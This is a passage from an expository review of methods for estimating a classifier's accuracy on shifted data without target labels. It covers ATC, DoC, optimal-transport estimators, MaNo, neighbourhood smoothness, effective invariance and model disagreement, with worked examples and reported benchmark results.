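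$$\hat a_T-a_T=(\text{share wrong but above }t)-(\text{share right but below }t).$$

The choice of $t$ makes the two shares equal on source data. As Garg and colleagues point out, the threshold works on target data only if the shares are equal there too, although their size can change. If the target errors in the example were at 0.91, 0.72, 0.61, 0.52 and 0.44, two wrong predictions would be above the threshold and one right prediction below it. The true accuracy would be 50%, and the estimate would be 10 points too high. Checking whether the shares are equal requires target labels.

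(Sampling noise adds a smaller error. By a bound that Garg and colleagues prove, 10,000 labelled source examples are enough to bring the estimate within about 3 points on fresh source data, with 95% probability. The bound gives no protection against a shift.)

### How well the threshold carried over

Garg and colleagues compared ATC with the direct DoC estimate after applying temperature scaling to every model. The image classifiers were convolutional networks and the text classifiers were small language models from 2019, so the results cover only models of that period. With negative entropy as the score, the MAE on natural shifts of ImageNet was 0.80 points for ATC and 5.76 for DoC. On artificially corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, the MAE was 3.87 for ATC and 11.08 for DoC. On Amazon reviews by new reviewers, where the task is to predict the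 star rating, it was 1.59 for ATC and 2.28 for DoC.

The first result comes from only four target datasets, compared with 95 for the CIFAR-10 corruptions. ATC's errors were also far larger, at 7 to 18 points, when the target data contained subgroups the network had never seen.

Without scaling, ATC's errors on the three tests were 2.06, 4.21 and 1.60 points. These were still lower than DoC's errors with scaling, so scaling does not explain ATC's advantage.

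A third method in the same comparison helps explain why ATC did better. It sorts source examples into ten bins by confidence, measures the accuracy in each bin, and averages these accuracies, weighted by the share of target examples in each bin. Apart from the coarseness of the bins, this would be exact if predictions at a given confidence were right as often on target data as on source data. Its errors were 6.50, 10.20 and 2.29 points, about the same as DoC's. So correcting calibration in more detail on source data helped little, which suggests that predictions at the same confidence were right less often after the shift.

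ATC probably does better because it responds more strongly to drops in confidence. With a threshold of 0.70, an example whose confidence falls from 0.75 to 0.65 lowers ATC's estimate of the number of correct predictions by 1, but lowers AC's by only 0.1. This helps when accuracy falls faster than confidence, but it can also cause errors. If every target prediction has a confidence of 0.80 and 80% of them are right, AC is exactly correct, while ATC with the same threshold estimates an accuracy of 100%.

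The choice of score matters too, and the better one depends on the kind of shift. On corrupted ImageNet images, the MAE after scaling was 4.89 points with entropy and 2.53 with maximum confidence. On the natural shifts, it was 0.80 with entropy and 2.17 with maximum confidence. A user who doesn't know which kind of shift to expect therefore can't pick the better score in advance.

Before temperature scaling, entropy gave a lower error than confidence on the corrupted images as well, 2.61 against 3.34. Scaling can change which score does better because, with three or more classes, it can change the order of the examples. For example, raw scores of 3, 2 and −10 give a confidence of 0.73, and raw scores of 3, 1 and 1 give 0.79. With a temperature of 2, the confidences become 0.62 and 0.58, so the first example ranks above the second. With two classes, the order can't change, and the confidence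 and entropy scores always give the same estimate.

### A case where ATC is provably right

To understand when a threshold still works on new data, Garg and colleagues analysed a problem with two classes and two features. One feature, $r$, is reliable. It is always positive for one class and negative for the other, and $|r|$ is spread evenly between $\gamma$ and $c$. The other feature, $q$, is spurious. It is either 1 or −1 and usually matches the class, but only by association. In photographs of cows and camels, $r$ might be the shape of the animal and $q$ the background, since most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand.

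The classifier predicts a class from the sign of a weighted sum of the features, $w_r r+w_q q$, and its confidence rises with the sum's distance from zero. The shift changes only how often the background matches the animal. Garg and colleagues proved that for any such classifier with $w_r>0$, ATC's estimate using the confidence score converges to the true target accuracy as the amount of data grows, however much the association between background and animal changes.

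Numbers show why. Let $w_r=1$, $w_q=0.4$, and let $|r|$ range from 0.1 to 1.1.

1. If the background matches the animal, the sum is at least 0.5 away from zero on the correct side. All these predictions are right and fairly confident.
2. If the background is misleading, the sum is $|r|-0.4$ in the correct direction, so the classifier is wrong whenever $|r|$ is below 0.4. That happens for 30% of misleading photographs.
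3. Suppose 20% of source photographs are misleading. The source error is 6%, so the threshold has to cut off the 6% with the lowest confidence. These are the misleading photographs with $|r|$ between 0.25 and 0.55.
4. Half of the photographs below the threshold are classified correctly. They balance the misleading photographs with $|r|$ below 0.25, which are wrong but above the threshold.
5. If 60% of target photographs are misleading, the error rises to 18%. The share below the threshold also triples to 18%, because all the photographs below it are misleading ones too.

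DoC doesn't have this property. With these weights, it predicts an accuracy gap of about 6 points, but the true gap is 12. Doubling both weights doesn't change any predictions, but it raises DoC to about 9 points. In a simulation of the same problem, Garg and colleagues found that ATC tracked the accuracy while AC and DoC did not.

The proof requires the reliable feature to keep its distribution. Suppose that in the target data $|r|$ only reaches 0.5, so that no animal has a very distinctive shape. Of the misleading photographs, 75% are now wrong but only 62.5% fall below the threshold. If 60% of the photographs are misleading, the true accuracy is 55% and ATC gives 62.5%. The shrinkage has removed some of the right predictions below the threshold, those with $|r|$ between 0.50 and 0.55, while the confident errors remain. Garg and colleagues report the same direction of bias, towards overestimating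 accuracy. (In this example a milder shrinkage, down to 0.55, would do no harm.)

Even without such a change, the amount of source data needed can be large. Only misleading photographs determine the threshold, so the error bound depends on how many of those the source data contain, rather than on the total number of photographs.

### Using the mix of predicted classes

AC, DoC and ATC all compute a score for each example and ignore which class the classifier chose. Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and foxes calls every target image a cat, with confidence 0.9. AC estimates its accuracy at 90%. If the three animals are equally common, its accuracy is actually 33%. Anyone who expected equal numbers could have seen from the predicted classes alone that something was wrong.

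Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, turned this observation into an estimator. They assume that the classes are as common in the target data as in the source data. Each target example must then receive one label from a pool with the source proportions, and the labels go where the classifier gives them the most probability overall. The accuracy estimate is the average probability of the assigned labels:

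$$\hat a_{\mathrm{COT}}=\max_{\ell}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_{\ell_i}(x_i),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the label assigned to example $i$. They call the method confidence optimal transport (COT), because finding the assignment is an optimal transport problem: moving one distribution onto another at the least cost. The cost of giving an example a label is one minus the probability of that label.

A cat-or-dog classifier gives four target images cat probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. It predicts "cat" for all four, and AC is 0.75. If half the images should be dogs, COT must assign the dog label to two of them. It chooses the last two because they have the highest dog probabilities, 0.3 and 0.4. The average of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4 is 0.60, so COT estimates an accuracy of 60%. If two of the images really are dogs, the true accuracy is 50%, and COT is closer than AC.

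AC is the same calculation without the constraint, since every example takes its most probable label. COT can therefore never estimate a higher accuracy than AC. This usually helps, because AC is usually too high.

Unlike AC, COT also has a guarantee against very optimistic estimates. Let $d$ be the smallest share of predictions that would have to change for the predicted mix of classes to match the true mix. Lu and colleagues call this difference "pseudo-label shift". In the example $d$ is 0.5, because two of the four cat predictions would have to become dogs. The true error is at least $d$. If the class proportions haven't changed, COT must reassign at least a share $d$ of the predictions to labels that weren't the classifier's first choice, and each of those labels has a probability of at most 0.5. The estimated error is therefore at least $d/2$, however overconfident the classifier is.

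A second version, COTT, adds a threshold, as in ATC. It makes the same assignment on source data and sets the threshold so that the share of source examples with a cost at or above it equals the source error. The estimated target error is the share of target examples with a cost at or above that threshold. A few extreme costs affect this estimate less than they would affect an average.

The table gives the MAE in percentage points that Lu and colleagues measured after temperature scaling.

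| Target data | AC | DoC | ATC, confidence | ATC, entropy | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Corrupted ImageNet | 10.3 | 9.3 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Natural ImageNet shifts | 8.5 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Tumour slides, new hospitals | 9.4 | 9.4 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
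| Cell microscopy, new batches | 5.2 | 8.4 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Toxic online comments | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

COT beat AC on every dataset. COTT was best on several of the corrupted and natural image sets, but no method was consistently best on the last four rows. The better score for ATC again depended on the shift, with confidence better on corrupted ImageNet and entropy better on the natural shifts, although Lu and colleagues used a different network from Garg and colleagues. The two ATC columns are identical for the tumour slides and the comments because those datasets have two classes.

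COTT did worst on the online comments, where it overestimated the error. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in class proportions between source and target data, which breaks the assumption behind the method. The four-image example shows the same effect if all four images are cats. The classifier is then 100% accurate, and COT's estimate of 60% is further from the truth than AC's 75%.

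The time needed to compute the assignment grows with the cube of the number of examples, so Lu and colleagues split large datasets into batches of up to 10,000, each of which took about 10 seconds.

### A test on radar at sea

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (November 2026) shows most clearly how AC and COT react as the predicted mix drifts. It uses echoes from a coastal radar in Yantai, China, which observed steel buoys and passing cargo ships over three days in seas ranging from fairly calm to rough. Waves also return echoes, called clutter, and a detector trained in one set of sea conditions may mistake them for objects in another. The researchers trained eight detectors, each on one of 71 recordings, and tested each on the other 70.

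For every test they measured $d$, the distance between the predicted and true mixes of classes. AC's error grew clearly with $d$. The error of the transport estimator, which uses the same formula as COT, showed no such trend and mostly stayed below 10 points.

The radar study compares the methods by a balanced MAE. It groups the tests by the detector's true error rate, averages the estimation errors within each group, and weights the groups equally. Severe failures therefore count as much as the more common mild ones, and the values are not comparable with an ordinary MAE. When the task was only to tell objects from clutter, the balanced MAE was 32.2 points for AC, 31.5 for DoC, 27.1 for ATC, 3.8 for the transport estimator and 2.2 for its thresholded version. With five classes, all the methods did worse, but the transport estimator (9.5) and its thresholded version (6.2) still had much smaller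 errors than ATC (31.4 with entropy).

Part of the difference arises because, with two classes, the confidence of a prediction is never below 0.5. AC's estimate of the error therefore can't exceed 50%, however badly the detector fails, while the transport estimator's can. The setting also suits the transport estimator, which assumes that the mix of classes varies little. The buoys stay in place while the sea changes, so the mix probably was similar between recordings.

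Even when class proportions stay constant, some failures don't change how often a model predicts each class. A detector that always swaps two equally common classes, with high confidence, predicts each class as often as before. Its accuracy on those classes is zero, but the transport estimator gives a low error estimate. The radar study acknowledges this limit.

### Norms of the output matrix

One can also write all the outputs as a matrix $Q$ with a row for each of $N$ target examples and a column for each of $K$ classes, and summarise it by its size. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, proposed the score

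$$\left(\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}Q_{ik}^{4}\right)^{1/4}.$$

Raising the probabilities to the fourth power gives the large ones most of the weight. With three classes, a completely certain row adds 1 to the sum, while a row of three equal probabilities adds only 0.04. Xie and colleagues prove that the fourth power of the score falls linearly as the average uncertainty of the predictions rises, with uncertainty measured by a relative of ordinary entropy. MaNo is therefore closely related to AC and the entropy measures.

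The argument that such scores should track accuracy is geometric. A raw score indicates how far an example lies from a decision boundary in the network's feature space. If the boundaries run through sparsely populated regions, as they should in a good classifier, most examples are far from them and most predictions are right. If a shift moves many examples close to the boundaries, errors become more likely. The argument assumes that the distances remain meaningful under the shift, so a network that confidently places examples on the wrong side of a boundary can still get a high score.

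MaNo adds up each row of its matrix separately, so it can't detect a collapse in the mix of predicted classes. The nuclear norm, which Deng, Suh and colleagues proposed as an accuracy score in 2023, can detect it. The norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the matrix extends in independent directions. If a classifier sorts four images into two classes with complete certainty, the nuclear norm is 2 when all four go to one class and 2.83 when two go to each. MaNo gives both cases the same score. The 2025 benchmark by Deng, Tu and colleagues builds on the same combination of confidence and spread over the classes, which they call "dispersity".

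MaNo also introduces a new way to turn raw scores into the entries of $Q$. The softmax function uses the exponential $e^z$, which magnifies errors in large raw scores. When the outputs on a batch are too uncertain by a fixed criterion, Xie and colleagues replace the exponential with the first three terms of its series, $1+z+z^2/2$. For raw scores of 4, 2 and 0, softmax gives a top probability of 0.87, and the polynomial gives 0.68. One flaw is that the polynomial increases as the raw score falls below −1, so a class with a raw score of −3 gets more weight than one with a raw score of 0.

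The table gives the $R^2$ of a straight-line fit between each measure and accuracy, averaged over three networks. PACS and DomainNet are image datasets that show the same kinds of object in different styles, such as photographs and sketches.

| Target data | AC | ATC | Nuclear norm | COT | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted ImageNet | 0.981 | 0.976 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| PACS, new styles | 0.437 | 0.486 | 0.609 | 0.857 | 0.891 |
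| DomainNet, new styles | 0.671 | 0.507 | 0.805 | 0.894 | 0.899 |

On corruptions every measure again works. On new styles, AC and ATC fit poorly, and COT and MaNo fit well. ATC's low values are a warning against generalising from its success on natural shifts of ImageNet. (Xie and colleagues also report near-perfect values on cell microscopy, but the rank correlations there are almost all exactly 1, with an occasional 0.5. That is the pattern one would expect from ranking only three datasets.)

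Most of MaNo's lead over the nuclear norm on PACS seems to come from the polynomial. For one network, MaNo's $R^2$ there was 0.541 with softmax and 0.827 with the new rule. The same rule raised the nuclear norm's $R^2$ from 0.609 to 0.851, slightly above MaNo's. It did not help AC, whose $R^2$ fell from 0.594 to 0.574.

MaNo's small lead over COT matters less in practice than it appears to, because COT estimates accuracy directly, while MaNo gives a score between 0 and 1 that has to be converted to an accuracy. As with the fitted DoC, this requires fitting a line on labelled examples of shifted data. Xie and colleagues fitted such lines for MaNo and AC on one set of ImageNet corruptions, then tested them on ten new kinds of corruption applied to re-collected images. The new MaNo results stayed close to the original line, while the AC results followed a visibly different one. They did not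 show that a line fitted on corruptions also works for new styles. MaNo's switch between the exponential and the polynomial is also a risk, because two similar batches on opposite sides of the criterion get scores on different scales.

The ranking also depends on the network. Xie and colleagues found that AC worked particularly well for ConvNeXt, but DoC fitted poorly for the same network in the benchmark by Deng, Tu and colleagues. AC and DoC should fit about equally well for any one network, so the two findings conflict unless differences in the datasets or training explain them.

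### Corrections for each class, and evidence from outside the model

In a comparison from October 2026, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues tested a drastic change in class proportions. They evaluated classifiers of heart images under artificial shifts, using only target images from the two rarest classes. The accuracy estimate was off by 15.1 points with average confidence, 14.4 with DoC and 3.2 with ATC. Fitting a separate correction for each class reduced DoC's error to 5.1 points, presumably because the overall correction mostly reflects overconfidence on the common classes. Using a separate threshold for each class only reduced ATC's error to 3.1 points.

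ATC's good result depended on which score it used. Its error was 18.8 points with energy, which combines the model's raw scores without first turning them into probabilities. Using separate thresholds reduced the error to 4.5 points. This would be a difficult case for COT because its assumption about class proportions is badly wrong for a batch containing only rare classes.

Li, Zhao and colleagues object that all such methods take their evidence about the target data solely from the model under evaluation, so a shift that biases the model's predictions also biases the evidence. COT is a partial exception, because it takes the expected class proportions from the source labels. Li, Zhao and colleagues add a second source of evidence, a foundation model that performs well across many kinds of data. This can expose errors that the first model makes with confidence, but only where the foundation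 model is reliable, which also has to be judged without target labels.

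## What does a prediction's stability under small input changes reveal?

The estimators above run the classifier once on each target input. Running it again on slightly altered copies of that input gives further evidence without labels. If the classifier classifies a photograph as a fox, but as a dog after a two-degree rotation, its first prediction probably depended on fragile features of the image.

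Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2022) built an accuracy predictor on this idea in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*. For each target input $x$, they generate altered copies $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(n)}$, classify them all, find the most common prediction and take the share of copies that receive it. The neighbourhood smoothness of the classifier on the target data is the average of these shares:

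$$\mathrm{smoothness}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\;\max_k\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\bigl[f(x^{(i)})=k\bigr].$$

Suppose the classifier of cats, dogs and foxes receives ten slightly altered copies of a photograph and labels seven of them fox, two dog and one cat. The most common label's share is 0.7. For a second photograph, it labels all ten copies cat, so the share is 1.0. For a third, it labels five dog, four cat and one fox, so the share is 0.5. Smoothness is the average of the three shares, 0.73. The calculation doesn't use the true labels, so the first photograph's share is 0.7 even if it shows a cat.

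The calculation uses only predicted classes, so it works for a model that returns labels without probabilities, and temperature scaling can't change the result. But smoothness can't be read directly as accuracy. With two classes, the most common prediction always covers at least half of the copies, so smoothness is at least 0.5 even for a classifier that gets every input wrong. Like the fitted DoC, smoothness must be converted to an accuracy with a fitted line.

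### Which changes count as small

The word "manifold" in the title refers to an idea about where real data lie. Nearly all possible grids of coloured pixels look like static. The few that look like photographs form something like a thin curved sheet, the manifold, in the space of all possible grids. Rotating a photograph of a fox slightly moves it along the sheet to another plausible photograph of a fox, while replacing its pixels with random values moves it off the sheet. A classifier that has learnt what foxes look like should keep its answer as long as the photograph stays on the sheet and still shows a fox.

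No known equation describes the data manifold, so the method uses altered copies of an input as its neighbours. Smoothness therefore measures stability only under the chosen alterations. The later version of the paper calls the measure "neighborhood invariance", which is closer to what the formula computes.

Whether the method works can depend on the choice of alteration. With random erasing, which blanks out a patch of the image, the straight-line fit between smoothness and accuracy had an $R^2$ of only 0.303, against 0.892 for the main result on images. This is probably because an image with a blank patch is not a plausible photograph, and because the patch sometimes covers the object, in which case a good classifier should change its prediction.

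Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, show that mild alterations to an image differ widely in how often they change a network's prediction. They applied each of six alterations to every image. On small photographs of objects, compressing the image changed 21.7% of predictions and brightening it by a tenth changed 2.8%, although brightening altered the pixels about twice as much. On photographs of landscapes and buildings, the same compression changed only 3.2%. On retinal scans of 28 by 28 pixels, a two-degree rotation changed no predictions, because no pixel moves by as much as half its own width. As a result, a ranking of models by their consistency under a single alteration agreed only loosely with the ranking based on all six (a Kendall correlation of 0.44, where 1 means the same order).

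Text is harder than images to alter without changing the correct label. A language model can replace a few hidden words, but it may turn "the battery lasts for days" into "the battery lasts for minutes", which makes the review negative. A sentiment classifier that still calls the review positive is then wrong, but its unchanged prediction counts as smoothness and so as evidence of accuracy.

### The experiments of 2022

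Ng and colleagues tested the measure on more than 3,000 models and more than 100 pairs of training and test domains. The tasks were image classification, sentiment analysis and natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives two of the main results, with ATC (the count of examples above a confidence threshold) for comparison. RoBERTa is a language model from 2019.

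| Models | $R^2$, smoothness | $R^2$, ATC | MAE, smoothness | MAE, ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 0.892 | 0.629 | 3.97 | 4.38 |
| RoBERTa sentiment classifiers | 0.972 | 0.863 | 1.29 | 3.54 |

The sentiment result comes from comparing RoBERTa models with each other. When the comparison included different architectures, ATC ranked the sentiment models better than stability did. Kalita and Singh's retinal networks show how this can happen. Three of them had accuracies of 75.3%, 74.2% and 73.9%, but their predictions stayed the same for 95%, 88% and 81% of the alterations. The first two shared an architecture and differed only in training. No single line relating stability to accuracy could give the right accuracy for all three.

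Ng and colleagues also applied sentiment classifiers to patients' reviews of medicines on Drugs.com, and inference models to MedNLI, a set of sentence pairs whose first sentences come from clinical notes. Medical text is hard for a method based on alterations, because a small change of wording can reverse the meaning. If an alteration turns "hypertension" into "hypotension", the right answer may change too, so the model with more stable predictions may be less accurate.

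### The labels behind the line

The MAE columns compare methods that used different labels. To turn smoothness into an accuracy estimate, Ng and colleagues fitted a line relating smoothness to measured accuracy across other models on the same target set, which requires target labels. ATC uses labels only from the source data, yet on images its MAE came within half a point of the smoothness method's.

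The fitted line is useful only when other models' accuracies on the target data are known but the labels are unavailable. With the labels, one could run the new model on the labelled examples and count its errors. Competition organisers, for example, may publish the scores of past entries but keep the answers secret. A hospital that has just bought its first X-ray classifier has no such scores, so it cannot fit the line.

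*Operadic consistency* (2026) has since applied the same procedure to language models. It fitted lines from a consistency rate to accuracy on eleven models and used them to predict the accuracy of a twelfth, with a mean error of 3.0 points over four sets of questions and a largest error of 13.1. The paper correctly describes the protocol as label-free at prediction time, but fitting the lines requires the eleven models' graded answers to questions from the same set.

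The $R^2$ columns are less affected, since the fit to true accuracy uses the labels for both methods. These columns support the more modest claim that smoothness ranks similar models well on a given target set. That may be enough for choosing among candidates, and ranking doesn't require a fitted line.

### Adding confidence to stability

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, reached a similar measure by another route. Their earlier work had trained networks to recognise how far an image had been turned. Here they turned the image and checked whether the classifier gave the same answer. Their measure, effective invariance, also takes account of how confident it was both times:

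$$\mathrm{EI}(x)=\begin{cases}\sqrt{p\,p'} & \text{if the predicted class is the same,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $p$ is the confidence on the original image and $p'$ the confidence on the altered one. If a classifier calls both versions a fox with confidences of 0.9 and 0.4, EI is 0.6. If it calls the second version a dog, EI is 0, however confident it was.

They computed EI for 150 ImageNet models, from early convolutional networks to the transformers of 2022. The alterations were quarter turns and the removal of colour. The linear correlation between average EI and accuracy was above 0.8 on every test set, including sketches, artistic renditions and ImageNet-A. On the shifted sets, EI tracked accuracy better than either average confidence or agreement did alone.

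One of their tests is closer to the situation of someone with a single deployed model. For each of six networks, they compared EI with accuracy across the corrupted versions of ImageNet and found a correlation above 0.9. That is encouraging, but they did not repeat the test on natural shifts, and nearly every measure in the previous sections also did well on corruptions.

A model can also become stable without becoming accurate. Deng and colleagues warn that networks designed to ignore rotation may break the link between stability and accuracy, since they would score highly on rotated copies whatever their accuracy. Ordinary training can have a milder effect. Fourteen versions of one network trained with heavily altered images followed a straight line on ordinary photographs and on renditions, but departed from it on ImageNet-A. So the alterations used to measure stability should ideally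 differ from those used in training, but people using somebody else's model may be unable to check this.

### Independent tests

*ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of ten estimators, is the broadest test of neighbourhood smoothness by other researchers. On each target set, it ranks trained models of different architectures by their scores and compares that ranking with the ranking by true accuracy. This method needs no fitted line, so smoothness and ATC can be compared on equal terms. The researchers did not test smoothness on their two text datasets because they saw no straightforward way to alter text.

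On the 27 image sets, the average rank correlation is 0.51 for smoothness and 0.67 for ATC. Smoothness had the higher correlation on 11 sets and ATC on 16. The selection below shows a pattern that is not visible in the averages.

| Target data | Smoothness | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| Re-collected ImageNet test set | 0.845 | 0.993 |
| Artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) | 0.859 | 0.742 |
| Objects from unusual viewpoints (ObjectNet) | 0.875 | 0.794 |
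| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 0.818 | 0.503 |
| Satellite images, new times and regions | 0.299 | 0.964 |
| Tumour slides, new hospital | −0.513 | 0.296 |
| Cell microscopy, new batches | −0.538 | 0.983 |
| Chest X-rays, ill women only | −0.786 | 0.052 |

Smoothness predicts accuracy well on ordinary pictures of objects. On ImageNet-A, where confidence is known to be misleading, it was the only one of the ten methods with a correlation above 0.7. It often fails outside everyday pictures, and on three of the medical and biological sets, more stable models tended to be less accurate.

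The alterations may be part of the reason. A change of colour that means nothing in a photograph of a dog may matter in a stained tissue slide. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) examined small images of tissue, skin lesions and blood cells, and found that the average prediction over altered copies systematically differs from the prediction on the original, contrary to a common assumption. But unsuitable alterations can't be the whole explanation, because in *ODP-Bench* the fall in confidence, which involves no alterations, also ranked models backwards on the tumour slides, the cells and the X-rays.

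The ranking also got worse as corruptions got stronger, which is when users most need an estimate.

### How much does stability repeat what confidence already shows?

A prediction near a decision boundary tends to have low confidence, and a small push is enough to change it. So stability and confidence should largely agree, and Kalita and Singh made the connection exact. Let the margin $\gamma$ be the gap between the two highest raw scores, and let $\Delta$ be the vector of changes that an alteration causes in the raw scores. If the alteration changes the predicted class, then

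$$\gamma\le\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert.$$

To overtake the leading class, another class must gain at least $\gamma$ on it. That gain is at most the sum of the sizes of the two classes' changes, which is at most $\sqrt2$ times the length of the full vector of changes.

If the raw scores for cat, dog and fox are 4, 2 and 0, the margin is 2. An alteration that lowers the cat score by 0.8 and raises the dog score by 0.6 has $\lVert\Delta\rVert=1$. The prediction can't change, because $\sqrt2\times1=1.41$ is below 2. If the cat score instead falls by 1.2 and the dog score rises by 1.0, the bound is 2.21, which is above the margin, so the prediction can change. In this case it does, because the dog score is now 3.0 and the cat score is 2.8.

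The original output already contains the margin, so altered copies can add information only through $\Delta$, and only if the scores of wrong predictions move further than those of right predictions with the same margin. Kalita and Singh compared wrong and right predictions on images with similar margins and found that the wrong prediction's scores moved further 51.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

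Their comparison of scores for spotting errors supports this. For 16 convolutional classifiers on clean data, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.876 with plain confidence and 0.700 with stability alone. A consistency score that averages stability with the steadiness of the confidence reached 0.819. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, stability did no better than chance. The stability and consistency scores also required seven runs of the network per image instead of one, and took 8 to 15 times as long.

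These results concern single predictions, and stability might still predict a dataset's accuracy better than it predicts individual errors. Kalita and Singh tested this on corrupted photographs. ATC had an MAE of 4.9 points with confidence as its score and 12.4 points with their consistency score. Average confidence had an MAE of 9.1 points. This does not refute the 2022 results, because the consistency score is not identical to neighbourhood smoothness and Kalita and Singh fitted no line. But it is evidence against replacing confidence with stability in an estimator that has only source labels.

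Deng and colleagues' finding that EI beats confidence alone seems to conflict with Kalita and Singh's result. Deng and colleagues compare whole models and use a quarter turn, while Kalita and Singh compare single predictions and use a rotation of two degrees. But the difference in strength alone doesn't explain the conflict, because when Kalita and Singh strengthened all six alterations, the consistency score got worse at spotting errors, falling from 0.903 to 0.755 for networks trained from scratch on that task.

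Stability helps find errors when the confidence itself is badly wrong. On noisy photographs, where the networks were overconfident by 38 points on average, the consistency score beat the margin at spotting errors by 0.05 to 0.11. Blurring was the most useful alteration because it removes some of the noise, and a prediction that changes as a result was probably a response to that noise. But a formula combining stability with confidence kept a worthwhile gain only when Kalita and Singh fitted it to labelled examples of other kinds of noise. When they fitted it to blur, weather and digital corruptions instead, it gained almost nothing on noisy images. To benefit from the formula, one would therefore need to know in advance roughly what kind of corruption the images have.

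### Stable and wrong

When cats, dogs and foxes are equally common, a classifier that labels every image a cat does no better than guessing. But it gives the same label to all ten altered copies of every photograph, so its smoothness is 1, the highest possible value. A perfect classifier also has a smoothness of 1, so any line or curve that predicts accuracy from smoothness alone will predict the same accuracy for both.

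Developers would notice a constant classifier before deploying it, but a shift in the data can push a working classifier partway towards constant predictions. Kalita and Singh's retinal networks were trained on scans of which 47% were normal and only 8% showed drusen, deposits under the retina. The test set had equal numbers of all four classes. One network recognised just 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other answers. Overall, it kept its predictions under 91.3% of alterations and was right 62.9% of the time. The same design with an output layer trained on photographs of objects was almost as stable, at 91.2%, but was right 86.4% of the time.

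The unequal classes explain part of this. When Kalita and Singh adjusted the outputs to the true mix of classes, the networks recognised an average of 53% of the drusen scans instead of 14%, and the gap between accuracy and consistency shrank by about 40%. They also trained a network on retinal scans alone to test whether features learnt from everyday photographs caused the gap, but a large gap remained.

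The chest X-rays in *ODP-Bench* are probably a similar case. Every image in that target set shows an ill woman, so a model's accuracy is the share of images it classifies as ill. A model strongly biased toward "healthy" would make very stable but mostly wrong predictions, which would produce the negative correlation.

Checking the mix of predicted classes, as COT does, immediately exposes the classifier that always predicts the same class. It helps less with the retinal scans, because COT assumes the mix of classes stays the same, and there it had changed. Stable predictions can also be wrong when a model doesn't favour one class. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found that 60% of two language models' wrong answers to financial questions stayed highly consistent when the questions were altered.

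## What does disagreement between models reveal?

Neighbourhood smoothness changes the input, but one can also change the classifier and keep the input fixed. Training a neural network is partly random, because the weights start at random values and the training examples come in random order. Running the same training program twice on the same data therefore gives two networks that disagree on some inputs, and counting those inputs doesn't require labels.

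Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that two such networks disagree about as often as either is wrong. For example, networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images had an average error of 33.7%, and pairs that differed only in their starting weights disagreed on 30.7% of the test images. Across many network variants and three image datasets, the error was usually between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate, so the agreement rate usually overestimates accuracy slightly.

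The disagreement rate could have been anything from zero, if both networks made identical mistakes, to twice the error, if they never failed on the same image. Nakkiran and Bansal had reported in 2020 that the disagreement rate nearly equals the error for networks trained on separate data. Networks trained on the same examples agree more often, as one would expect, but only slightly. When both the data and the starting weights differed, the disagreement rate was 34.8%.

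With two classes, two networks disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right. If each has an error of $\varepsilon$ and both are wrong on a share $s$ of the inputs, their disagreement rate is $2(\varepsilon-s)$. The finding that this rate matches $\varepsilon$ therefore means that $s=\varepsilon/2$, so each network shares half of its mistakes with the other. If two networks with 90% accuracy made independent errors, both would be wrong on 1% of inputs and they would disagree on 18%. For them to disagree on 10%, both would have to be wrong on 5%.

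By the same algebra, agreement exceeds accuracy by $2s-\varepsilon$, which is the error of the estimate. Suppose a shift raises each network's error to 30%, and they share two thirds of their mistakes, so $s$ is 20%. They disagree on 20% of the inputs, so the estimated accuracy is 80%, but the true accuracy is 70%.

### Calibration as an explanation

Jiang and colleagues proved that agreement between networks equals accuracy, on average over training runs, if the networks' votes are calibrated. Votes are calibrated if, for example, among all the photographs that 80% of the runs call a cat and 20% call a dog, 80% show cats and 20% show dogs.

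1. Pick two runs at random. They agree if both say "cat" or both say "dog", which has a probability of $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$.
2. Suppose that 80% of these photographs show cats and 20% show dogs. This is what calibration means here.
3. A randomly chosen run is right if it says "cat" about a cat or "dog" about a dog. The probability is $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$.

The true labels are distributed in the same way as the votes of another run, so comparing a run with the labels gives the same result as comparing it with a second run. The argument works for any other split of the votes, and averaging over all the splits gives the equality for the whole dataset. It also works under distribution shift, as long as the votes are calibrated on the target data. (The 68% is the accuracy of a single run. The majority vote is right about 80% of these photographs.)

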